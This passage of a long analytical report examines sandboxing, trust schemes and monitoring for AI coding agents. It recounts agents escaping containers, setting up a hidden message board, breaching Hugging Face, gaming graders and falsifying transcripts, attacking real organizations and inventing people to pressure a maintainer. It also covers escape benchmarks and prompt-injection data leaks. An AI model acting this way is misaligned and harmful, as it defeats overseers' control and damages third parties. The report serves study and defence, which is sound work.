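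The tester study only partly changed Willison's mind. He accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve one action after another, but points to the 11% of dangerous commands it would have allowed. He also wants independent confirmation of the prompt injection results, and doubts that any version of auto mode could stop a malicious package that looks like a normal part of running the tests. Caper might catch some such packages because it watches what a program does.

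In May 2026 Anthropic described auto mode as "one layer of defense-in-depth inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one". On this account, the two protections cover each other's gaps. A sandbox can't detect that the agent is about to delete the wrong job, and auto mode's classifier can't guarantee that a cloud key stays on the laptop. In the phishing exercise at Anthropic, for example, a reviewer who checked for the user's consent would have found that the user had given it.

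As a principle, that answers Willison well, but the products follow it unevenly. Codex's reviewer works at the boundary of a sandbox that is on by default. In Claude Code, auto mode and the sandbox are separate settings, and only auto mode is on by default. A user who keeps the default settings may therefore have the classifier without the sandbox that Anthropic says should surround it.

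## The case for building trust in the agent

The people who write a sandbox's rules, a data policy or a reviewer's instructions can't foresee every situation an agent will get into. Suppose that, after the failed push to GitHub, the agent finds a second token in an old file that the engineer has forgotten about, and no rule mentions that token. The agent is still safe here if it treats the failed push as a reason to ask, but if it treats the failure as an obstacle, it will try the token, and then something else if that attempt is blocked.

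The main argument for building trust in the agent itself is that an agent that consistently avoids overstepping in many different situations is safe even where nobody thought to set a limit. Good behaviour also matters inside the sandbox. A sandbox can't prevent a faulty fix, but one is less likely to be accepted if the agent reports its doubts about its own work.

### Why hardening alone may lose

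In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke out of their sandboxes and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, helped investigate. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, published that September, she calls focusing solely on securing test environments a "losing battle." Developers can harden their sandboxes, she argues, but in six months the agents will be much more capable, and if they have the same motives, they will try their hardest to find holes.

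The formula for repeated prompt injections, 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ, illustrates her point if *n* is the number of times agents try to get out and *q* is the chance that any one try works. With invented figures of 10,000 tries and a 1 in 10,000 chance each, at least one succeeds 63% of the time. If the next model is ten times better at finding flaws, a success is nearly certain. But if training also makes that model try only a hundredth as often, the chance falls to about 10%. Hardening a sandbox lowers *q*, though *q* rises again as models become more skilled, while giving them better motives lowers *n*.

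Cotra's claim is about hardening *alone*, and it depends on attack improving faster than defence. Defenders get better models too, and OpenAI is now developing tools that use its own models to test its sandboxes for weaknesses. It isn't obvious which side gains more. Cotra proposes a new science and enforced minimum standards, so that models are no longer motivated to cheat on tests. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, agrees that better safeguards won't be enough and that training has to change, but adds, "We do not know how to do that."

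### The AI-box debate

The argument predates today's agents. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, described a common exchange. One person proposes keeping an AI on sealed hardware, with a single text channel to its programmers, until they are convinced it is safe. The other answers that an AI much smarter than people would talk the programmers into letting it out, because "Humans are not secure."

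Yudkowsky tested whether an AI could persuade a human gatekeeper to release it by playing the AI himself against people who were sure they would refuse. The two sides typed to each other for at least two hours. The AI's player could not offer the gatekeeper any real-world reward or threat, and the gatekeeper had to release the AI voluntarily, not through a trick. Yudkowsky promised to pay the gatekeeper $10 in the first game and $20 in the second if they held out, and he won both. In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible*, he reports playing three more games for higher stakes, winning one and losing two.

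Both sides agreed never to reveal what they had typed, so nobody else can judge what persuaded the gatekeepers. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", but they do count against the belief that a person who has firmly decided to say no can't be talked out of it.

*Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines ways to confine an "Oracle AI", which acts on the world only by answering questions, and ways to shape its motives. It concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous. Confinement can't remove all of the danger, because an answer is useful only if somebody acts on it.

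Defenders of confinement reply that the keeper sets the rules, so even a much smarter AI could lose. The keeper can limit the topics, rotate the staff, and deny anyone who talks to the AI the power to release it. Yudkowsky's games don't show that a well-run box would fail, because his rules excluded most of these precautions. His gatekeeper had sole power to release the AI, had to keep talking, and could not consult friends. He suggested a committee of gatekeepers as a future variant.

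This reply would be stronger if the confined system only had to answer questions. A coding agent has to install packages, run programs and publish its work, and each of these needs an exception to the rules. In July, OpenAI's models got out of their sandboxes through a package server they had access to for installing software. An agent today also doesn't need to be very persuasive to get past a person who approves nearly every prompt.

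### Trusting and relying

If limits can't do everything, people will have to trust agents to some degree. The philosophy paper *Trust and Antitrust* (Baier, 1986) distinguishes trusting someone from merely relying on them. Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, might have been disappointed if he had slept in, but he would not have let them down, because they relied on his habits rather than on his good will towards them. Baier's first definition of trust is "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". A shopper who thinks that only the security guard stops people from poisoning the food relies on those people's fear and doesn't trust them.

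The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that people who monitor and constrain others may rely on them but don't trust them. An engineer who puts an agent in a sandbox and has a classifier check its actions is therefore relying on the sandbox and the classifier. Security engineers use "trusted component" in yet another sense, which requires no confidence in anyone's good will.

Baier was writing about people, and it is doubtful that a model has good will in her sense, but two of her observations still apply to agents. The first is that trust involves discretion. A reader objected that a child sent to post a letter has none. Baier answered that life is full of surprises, and gave the example of mailboxes in Washington that were closed for security on Inauguration Day. An agent sent to fix a failing test can also meet surprises, such as a fault in a package that nobody had thought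 about.

She also observes that good will is not enough. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kind the intention, by taking on more than the parents entrusted. An agent's overeager action fits the same description. A trustworthy agent would have to recognize the limits of its job even when nobody has spelled them out.

If an agent never has any discretion, its record shows only that the limits held. For example, an agent that has never held a credential gives no evidence of how it would use one. Employers address this problem with new employees by giving them a little responsibility and adding more if things go well, and several schemes now try to do the same for agents.

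### Five levels of autonomy

Such a scheme needs a way to describe how much freedom an agent has. Engineers have used scales for this for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea equipment, and itself adopts a newer scale from Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. That scale has five levels, named after the user's role. With the failing test, they might look like this:

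| Level | User's role | How the test gets fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The engineer finds the cause and plans the fix, and the agent helps when asked |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and the engineer can take over the agent's part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and writes the fix, but asks which approach the engineer prefers |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone and stops only when it is stuck or needs approval, for example to push |
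| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the engineer can only read the log or use an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent can work at level 1 if its developer makes it wait for instructions. They also separate autonomy from "agency", which depends partly on what the agent's tools let it do. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs unattended all day. They think the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but that careful development in a closed sandbox may be justified.

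"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" proposes that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates", which would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent with evidence that it stays within that level, and the body would run its own tests. A certificate would cover one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew it if any of these changed.

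The suggested test is less convincing. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help, then increases user involvement until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. An agent that succeeds alone counts as level 5. This is a useful measure of how much help the agent needs, but an agent that can finish a task alone can still do harm along the way.

### Promotion from intern to principal

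The Agentic Trust Framework is more explicit about how an agent should move up. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) describes four stages with job titles. An agent starts with narrow access, gains more on a good record, and loses it after failures. The repository agent might progress as follows:

| Stage | What the agent may do | What people do | Required for promotion |
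|---|---|---|---|
| Intern | Read the code and test logs, and report the likely cause | Oversee it continuously | At least 2 weeks |
| Junior | Propose a fix, then apply and push it once approved | Approve every action | At least 4 weeks, with over 95% of its recommendations accepted |
| Senior | Fix tests and push to its own branch, then notify the engineer | Check its work afterwards | At least 8 weeks, with over 99% accuracy |
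| Principal | Look after the whole test suite and refer unusual cases to the engineer | Set the strategy and keep checking its behaviour | No higher stage |

Time and accuracy make up the first of five "gates". The agent must also pass a security check, show some business value, have no critical incidents at its current stage, and get approval from the people responsible for it. Promotion to Principal also requires adversarial testing and the consent of a risk committee. According to *Agentic Trust*, an online summary of the framework, a critical incident sends an agent at any stage back to Intern, and three minor incidents in one evaluation period move it down one stage.

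The Cloud Security Alliance describes an unnamed healthcare IT team that started an agent with read-only access after a near miss with an automated workflow that had too many privileges. The agent moved up to the framework's Junior level after two weeks, and people soon approved more than 95% of its recommendations without changes. This is encouraging, but it is a single case told by the framework's promoters, and the account ends before the agent acts without approval.

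The 95% threshold is also weaker than it looks. People approve prompts so readily that an agent could qualify for promotion because its reviewer was tired. Claude Code users are much more critical of plans, so an agent judged on plans would fall far short of it. The result depends heavily on which decisions a company counts.

A clean record is also weak evidence about rare disasters. If an agent completes *n* tasks without a failure, and the tasks are independent and alike, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. Suppose the Senior agent handles ten tasks every working day for eight weeks. After 400 clean tasks, its failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 130. That bound is low enough to be useful for judging the risk of faulty fixes, which had a 1 in 100 chance in the invented figures for the repository task. For the leak, which had a 1 in 100,000 chance,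 the company would need about 300,000 clean runs. A good record can therefore justify fewer approvals for routine pushes much sooner than it can justify giving the agent a key to the company's cloud servers.

Access may also need to change during a single task. Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, thinks OpenAI went wrong by relying on an assessment made at the start of its test (reported in Ramesh, 2026, *When the sandbox won't hold*). An agent can gain new capabilities during a long task, and Alabi thinks each one should prompt a review of which tools the agent may use and whether it should continue. In the repository task, finding a second token would call for such a review.

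### How users extend trust in practice

Most users have no promotion scheme, but they do give agents more freedom over time. In a February 2026 study of millions of interactions, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions had all actions approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 or more (text in The Greek Courier, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026).

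Experienced users also interrupted Claude more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from a user's message until the agent stops.) These findings are compatible because someone who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, while someone who lets the agent run has to interrupt it. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupt more when something seems unusual. In Feng and colleagues' terms, these users move from approving towards observing, though they keep much more control than an off-switch would give them.

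The longest turns also grew, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The increase didn't jump when new models came out, which suggests that users were becoming more willing to let the agent continue. The typical turn still lasted only about 45 seconds. Anthropic concluded that people give models less freedom than the models can handle.

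Anthropic describes the change as "a steady accumulation of trust", but also says that some people may simply have adjusted the settings to suit themselves as they learned the product, since Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default at the time. People who disliked the agent may also have quit long before their 750th session, leaving the more trusting users. Even if users did come to trust the agent more, that doesn't show that it deserved their trust.

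### What OpenAI wants to train

Trusting agents is worthwhile only if developers can make them trustworthy. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026) names three habits the company is now training for.

The first is to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible. In the test that led to the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on a message board they had secretly set up. When agents could not solve a task honestly, they kept looking for other ways. OpenAI is therefore expanding its use of graders that score, during training, how a model did a task as well as whether it finished. A model can earn a reward for recognizing that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping. If the engineer's test fails because a server is down, the agent should say so and leave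 the test alone.

OpenAI also wants agents to distrust unauthorized instructions. One agent paused because it recognized that an action was outside its task, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO", which it took as permission. OpenAI is building training environments in which models learn to question such messages. This should also help with prompt injection, where the planted text is an instruction from someone with no authority to give it.

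The third habit is keeping to the original task and permissions over a long period, even after finding new tools or exposed credentials, or encountering persuasive agents. An agent with this habit would report the forgotten GitHub token instead of using it.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident extends the plan to all of development. The earliest stage of training will include more material about destructive actions and unauthorized access. During reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks for rewards, staff will use set thresholds to decide whether to contain a misbehaving model at once, correct it during the run, or wait until the next run. OpenAI will also test models it never releases, because the model mainly responsible for the incident was for internal use only.

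The report also explains why this will be difficult. Training had rewarded some of the bad behaviour. One agent, told to recreate a software library without seeing the original, broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. A better grader could have caught that. But OpenAI notes that finding a hidden shortcut is sometimes exactly what people want from an intelligent agent, so it is hard to define which shortcuts are unacceptable. In August this was still a plan, presented without evidence that the new training works.

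Some agents that found the message board refused to join in, although they had the same opportunity as the others. This supports the idea that an agent's dispositions matter when its limits fail, but it also shows that those dispositions varied between agents.

### Can a model's record carry over?

The comparison with employees has a weakness. A company that promotes a clerk after ten good years expects to keep the same person, but an AI model may be replaced within months. The Agentic Trust Framework resets an agent's evaluation completely when the underlying model changes, and the minimum times at its first three stages add up to 14 weeks. If a company adopted a new model every three months, its agent would never reach the fourth stage, Principal.

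The same model can behave very differently in a different setting. After the incident, OpenAI measured its model's tendency to compromise computer systems during the hacking test. That tendency fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model had the instructions and harness that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT. This is a large improvement from a simple change, but it means that a track record applies to a model together with its instructions, tools and surroundings, whereas an employee's habits presumably depend less on written instructions.

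Attackers make the problem worse. We learn little about how an agent will respond to a malicious bug report from watching it handle honest ones for a year, and text that deceives one copy of a model may also deceive thousands of others. People get fooled too, as the employee did in Anthropic's phishing exercise, but they usually remember it. An agent may start its next session with no memory of being fooled.

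Employees also have salaries and reputations to lose. Part of what looks like trust at work is the employer's dependence on employees' fear of these losses, which Baier would call reliance. Companies can't depend on a model to fear dismissal, so they have to find other grounds for confidence in it.

Thousands of copies of a model can work at once, so it can complete 300,000 runs far faster than any employee could. Its developer can also test it in simulated dangerous situations before anyone deploys it. The combined record of these runs is most useful when they resemble the new work and someone would have noticed any failures.

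The objection therefore applies more to permanent increases in access than to graded access. When a new model arrives, the engineer could require approval for its work on the repository for a while, limit its pushes to one branch, and compare its work with the old model's. If it does well, the engineer can drop the approvals fairly soon. The cloud key should stay outside the sandbox however good the old model's record was.

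## Does a sandbox hold against a capable agent?

Keeping the cloud key outside the sandbox protects it only if the agent stays inside. Engineers designed most sandboxes for ordinary programs, which follow instructions written in advance. An agent can examine its surroundings, guess at a weakness, test the guess, read the error message and keep trying for hours. In 2026 several organizations found out, some on purpose and some by accident, how well sandboxes hold against such an agent.

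### SandboxEscapeBench

In March 2026, *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al.) introduced SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that deliberately tests whether an agent can escape a container. Most of the team work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, and the lead author is at the University of Oxford. They put an agent in a container with a deliberate weakness and told it to get out. To succeed, it had to read a file on the host machine. The host was itself a virtual machine, so an agent that escaped the container was still in a sandbox.

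Of the benchmark's 18 scenarios, four have a weakness in the software that manages groups of containers, eight in the software that starts and runs each container, and six in the kernel. An expert rated each scenario from 1 to 5 by how long a security professional would need to escape, and two other experts checked the ratings. The agents were told to escape, but not what the weakness was. Each model had five tries at each scenario.

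The best models escaped reliably at the two easiest levels, which a professional would solve in under half an hour. Many of these scenarios reproduce common configuration mistakes, such as giving a container more privileges than it needs. At level 3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each escaped in 40% of runs. No model succeeded at levels 4 and 5, which include the hardest kernel scenarios. Many attempts cost about a dollar each, so an attacker could afford to make many.

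Models soon escaped from the hardest levels too. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Marchand and colleagues updated their paper to report that it had escaped at least once from every scenario. In all 14 of its failed runs, the agent crashed the sandbox while trying to get out. The researchers count a crash as a failure because in real use it would attract attention and end the agent's work. Some of the improvement probably came from a larger budget. The newer models could use 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) per run, 40 times as many as the earlier ones, and success rates had already been rising with the budget.

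Security experts already knew about every weakness in the benchmark, and nobody was monitoring the agents. The results therefore show that a capable agent will probably find a known weakness, but they are much weaker evidence about a sandbox without known weaknesses. Marchand and colleagues recommend treating a plain container as insufficient by default. They cite advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to use a hypervisor as a minimum, with further container isolation inside it.

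During development, the models also found four ways out that the researchers hadn't planned, two of them through default login details the team had left in place. The researchers overlooked these even though they were specialists building a test of sandboxes.

### One permitted service

The accidental test took place at OpenAI, which runs its agents' commands in isolated containers during training and evaluation. Many of these containers had no direct internet access. But agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let them use an in-house copy of Artifactory, a program that fetches and stores software packages. Artifactory could reach the internet, and many of the agents signed in to it with the same credential.

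According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble started during training on 8 May, when an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online documents that it had no way to open. OpenAI hadn't meant to set an impossible task. The agent tried to reach the internet through the package service and failed, but it left a file there. Four days later, another agent left a note in the service asking for a file it needed. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, until the service had become a message board for agents that OpenAI had intended to keep apart. They could do this with the shared credential, without exploiting a security flaw. By 26 May, agents had also used information from the board to help find a flaw in the service that gave them internet access.

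OpenAI noticed some of this activity as it happened:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who later handled the July outage didn't learn what this meant |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to a hacking test in which agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route to other systems | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
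| 5 July | The service had crashed under the agents' traffic, and responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service, removed the shared credential from new work and restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of the service's credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and connected them to the Hugging Face breach the next day |

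The decision on 27 June is the hardest to defend, because the responders had already identified the message board and the test behind it. Yet a week later, the people leading the response didn't realize that agents were coordinating. They treated the crash as a security fault in one service and fixed that service. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals should have led to an earlier response.

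### The breach of Hugging Face

The repair held for about a day. By 8 July, agents were back on the internet through the rebuilt service, and one soon started a new message board. The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and use security flaws. To measure the models' full capabilities, OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block such work.

Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigated the agents' behaviour from OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched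 never took part, but over 90% of the 533 active on the board during the main part of the attack quickly joined in.

Most of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had impossible tasks, and the board's discussions centred on the 198 of 898 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents soon worked out how to produce the answers without solving the tasks, but they expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained the answers too. In its first statement on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the attack as an attempt to get the test solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

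On 10 July, an agent found 14 working credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online and posted them on the board. Over the next three days, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and collected passwords and keys for the company's cloud accounts and internal messaging. They went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access to several groups of servers in under 13 hours. They also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on other companies' services.

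Two models took part: the public GPT-5.6 Sol and, in a larger role, an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Agents with more room to reason were more likely to end up on the message board. Persistence helps an agent fix a difficult bug, but here it kept agents working on tasks they should have abandoned.

Communication made the agents far more dangerous. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, even if it ran for a very long time. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others volunteered for experiments that might ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the rest of the group.

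A shared communication channel can greatly increase the number of agents that escape. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,200 agents each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out. If they can't communicate, about one escapes on average. If they share a message board, there is a 70% chance that at least one finds a way out and all 1,200 learn it. The average number of escapes rises to about 840, although no agent is any better at finding flaws.

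Three investigators spent a total of six days on site, concentrated on the week of the attack, and didn't check OpenAI's own report. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report, though they say it redacted nothing important beyond what they note in the text. They found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, apparently to fool the automated scorer rather than people. OpenAI reports that the tampering it observed never affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two statements may refer to different logs. If they refer to the same logs, they conflict, which matters because investigators depend on logs when everything else has failed.

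James Mickens, a co-designer of the Guillotine hypervisor, praises OpenAI and Anthropic for publishing reports at all. But in Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), he warns that the public needs more detail to fully verify their accounts. He adds that even in 2025, some people dismissed model-containment research as a defence against science fiction.

### Detection and the pause

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI's own alert went off on 19 July. By then, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The next day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and the two companies realized they were investigating the same attackers. OpenAI disclosed its role on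 21 July and stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July.

Before the incident, OpenAI had monitors that checked a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. They covered many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not these tests. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. By then OpenAI had used the incident to improve how well its monitors detect this kind of behaviour, so the estimate benefits from hindsight. An earlier alarm would have helped only if OpenAI's staff had acted on it, and on 27 June they received an alarm and let the test continue.

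OpenAI's new rules address that problem. For the most serious alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rules also require monitoring the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever it uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. High-risk code must run in a virtual machine behind two separate layers of network limits. OpenAI also removed the package service from the environment.

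On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Eight days later, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. OpenAI described the cost and the delay to its research as significant.

### Incidents at Anthropic, AISI and Google

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models reached the internet and broke into the systems of real organizations, affecting three organizations in total. The models didn't have to break out of the test environment, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided it, had left the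 internet available. Their instructions had described a simulation with no internet access. The two organizations Anthropic had reached by the time of the report hadn't noticed the intrusions.

The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognized that its target was real and continued. Claude Mythos 5 suspected this early on but reasoned its way back to thinking it was in a simulation, and published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran. The newest, an internal research model, stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. This seems right about how the models got online, but less so about Opus 4.7 continuing after it recognized that its target was real.

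Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Anthropic, too, had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic has since resumed most of that work under new safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking challenge that AISI ran 122 times with several models. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour.

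AISI had intentionally given these agents internet access, and none of them tried to break out of its sandbox. A stronger sandbox with the same access would not have helped. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, distinguishes whether an agent can reach a resource from what it may do there, and AISI's sandbox mainly controlled the first. AISI plans finer network controls and live monitoring. It also concludes that containment shouldn't depend on a model choosing not to test its limits.

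In all these incidents, the developer or tester had switched off safeguards the models normally have and asked the models to hack something. AISI found no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing. An engineer who asks an agent to fix a failing test is in a much safer position, but some of the same mistakes, such as sharing one credential too widely, are easy to make on an ordinary company network.

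### Were these just bad sandboxes?

Some people in the industry think the incidents reveal more about the sandboxes than about the agents. In TechRadar, the chief executive of Coder argues that a poorly constructed sandbox is easy to break out of and that events would have gone very differently with a properly configured one. He says many sandboxes lack the access controls and separated privileges that are common elsewhere in network security. As a vendor, he has a commercial interest in this view, but plenty of evidence supports it. OpenAI gave many agents the same credential, connected them to a service that could reach the internet, and then tested their hacking skills. Anthropic and Irregular didn't realize their test machines were online. Alderson, who had written about the problems of sandboxing agents in January, expected ordinary users to set up sandboxes badly and was surprised that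 the leading AI companies did too.

OpenAI's case is less clear than Anthropic's because OpenAI had tested its sandbox, and the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws in the package service. Careful configuration can't fix an unknown flaw, but it can limit what an agent gains by exploiting one.

The opposing view is that nobody can count on building a flawless sandbox, and one mistake is enough for an agent to escape. This resembles Cotra's argument that hardening alone is a losing battle. The repair of 5 and 6 July is good evidence for this view. OpenAI's security staff knew that agents had taken over the service. They rebuilt it, removed the shared credential and blocked the flaw they had found, but the agents got out again almost immediately through a different one. The reply is that OpenAI should have replaced a bad design instead of patching it, since the service still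 linked the agents to each other and to the internet.

In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), an engineer at the security company Trail of Bits reports an experiment in which GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model with strong hacking skills, escaped an ordinary virtual machine three times. Before the third escape, he had rebuilt the virtual machine software from the latest source code. The agent also crashed the host of a Firecracker virtual machine but failed to escape from it, though he thinks it might have with more time.

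In the note *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) passed on the finding with the comment "It won’t work". That is a fair verdict on ordinary virtual machines, but the Firecracker result is more encouraging. Updating the software made the agent work harder but didn't stop it. Switching to Firecracker, which has much less code to attack, did stop it, at least for a while. The comparison is limited evidence, since it comes from one engineer running one agent on one computer.

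### Green's account

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, describes himself as mostly a referee in the debate, but he criticizes OpenAI's security team in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026). He points out that an internal team saw the message board in May and did nothing, and that the company acted only when the service crashed. Even then, he writes, it rebuilt the machine without fixing a weeks-old, publicly known flaw in its kernel. These failures support the view that bad construction was to blame.

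But Green doesn't treat OpenAI as a special case. He mentions Anthropic's incidents and one in which Google's Gemini attacked some websites, and notes that outside investigators keep finding more traces of agent activity on public sites. The problem continued after the repairs of July and August. In late September, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest internal model after catching an agent communicating with a chatbot outside its environment. If that run had the new protections, the incident is a serious argument against relying on better-built sandboxes. At the least, it shows that OpenAI still hadn't closed every route out after weeks of expensive work on the problem.

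Willison (2026) quotes a passage from the essay that raises a different worry. The agents at OpenAI were in separate sandboxes, but they left each other instructions in the shared package service that changed what the recipients did. Green imagines the same situation with email, Slick or shared documents in place of the package service, and people's personal agents in place of the test runs. He writes that this has "exactly the ingredients that a worm needs" (a worm is a malicious program that spreads itself between computers). Neither side of the dispute fully accounts for the possibility that a harmful instruction could pass from agent to agent through a channel they all need for their work, even if every sandbox works as intended.

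### What would settle it

Part of the disagreement is over what "well built" means. After any escape, someone can name the setting, patch or design choice that would have prevented it and call the sandbox badly built. If any hole an agent finds counts as a building error, no escape could show that good construction isn't enough. A fair test would have to define a well-built sandbox before the agent goes in.

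Such a test could extend what Trail of Bits did. Several teams would each build the best sandbox they could for a realistic job, including a way to install packages, and outside inspectors would approve it in advance. Large numbers of agents running current models would then try to escape, with long time limits. Only some groups of agents would have a shared service. The organizers would sort the escapes by cause into configuration mistakes, known but unpatched flaws, and previously unknown flaws. The people who blame bad construction would be largely right if almost all the escapes came from the first two causes, and wrong if agents kept finding new flaws in approved sandboxes.

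The organizers would have to repeat the test with each new generation of models, because the second side's claim is about a trend. Within a few months, models went from no successes at SandboxEscapeBench's two hardest levels to at least one success on every scenario, so a sandbox that holds now may not hold six months later. The most important question is whether Firecracker and similar systems will continue to hold as models improve, or only delay escape by a generation or two.

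A test with no escapes would also need many runs to be convincing. By the 3/*n* bound, 300 attempts without an escape are still consistent with a true escape rate of about 1%. That rate would reassure someone running one agent, but OpenAI's July tests involved tens of thousands, so hundreds would get out. If the agents shared a message board, a single one that escaped could tell the others how to do it.

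OpenAI is well placed to collect some of this evidence, since it plans to have its own models attack its sandboxes continuously. The sandbox that failed in July had been tested, so outsiders would learn much more from published results showing how often these attacks succeed, and through which kinds of flaw, than from another assurance that a sandbox has been tested.

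## What harm can an agent do with the access it was given?

Even an agent that never escapes its sandbox can do its owner serious harm, because the sandbox must include access to whatever the task requires. In the repository example, that means private code and a way to publish changes to that code.

Misuse of valid access is also hard to spot afterwards. Anthropic notes that when planted text leads an agent to send data out, the log records only a successful, authorized request.

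### Two leaks through permitted routes

In Anthropic's phishing exercise, Claude leaked cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs without having to bypass any access controls. The employee's account could read the credentials and reach the internet, so Claude could too. Anthropic thinks a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same. That is a fair defense of the model, but it also means that a typical contractor's level of care would not have prevented the leak.

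After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt on the company's internal chat to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read that chat. Anthropic added a marker to the thread so that it would notice if an agent picked the prompt up. Letting agents read the chat may have been reasonable when someone first allowed it, but what people later posted there made that access dangerous.

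The second leak involved Claude Cowork, the office agent that runs code in a virtual machine with an allowlist of network destinations. Anthropic's own service was on the list because Cowork can't work without it. An outsider reported to Anthropic that a malicious file in the user's folder could lead Claude to upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on that service. The virtual machine worked as intended, and the proxy allowed the upload because the traffic was going to Anthropic.

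Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token. The proxy must run inside the virtual machine, because Cowork requests look the same as any other customer's when they reach Anthropic's servers. Anthropic also observes that the hypervisor and other established components held, while the part that failed was a proxy its own engineers had written. This raises a small concern about the fix, since finer checks usually require more custom software.

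### What an allowlist entry grants

Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. It now considers each entry a grant of power, because an agent that can reach a service can use every function the service offers. If *D* is the set of allowed destinations and *F*(*d*) is everything the agent can do at destination *d*, the list as a whole grants

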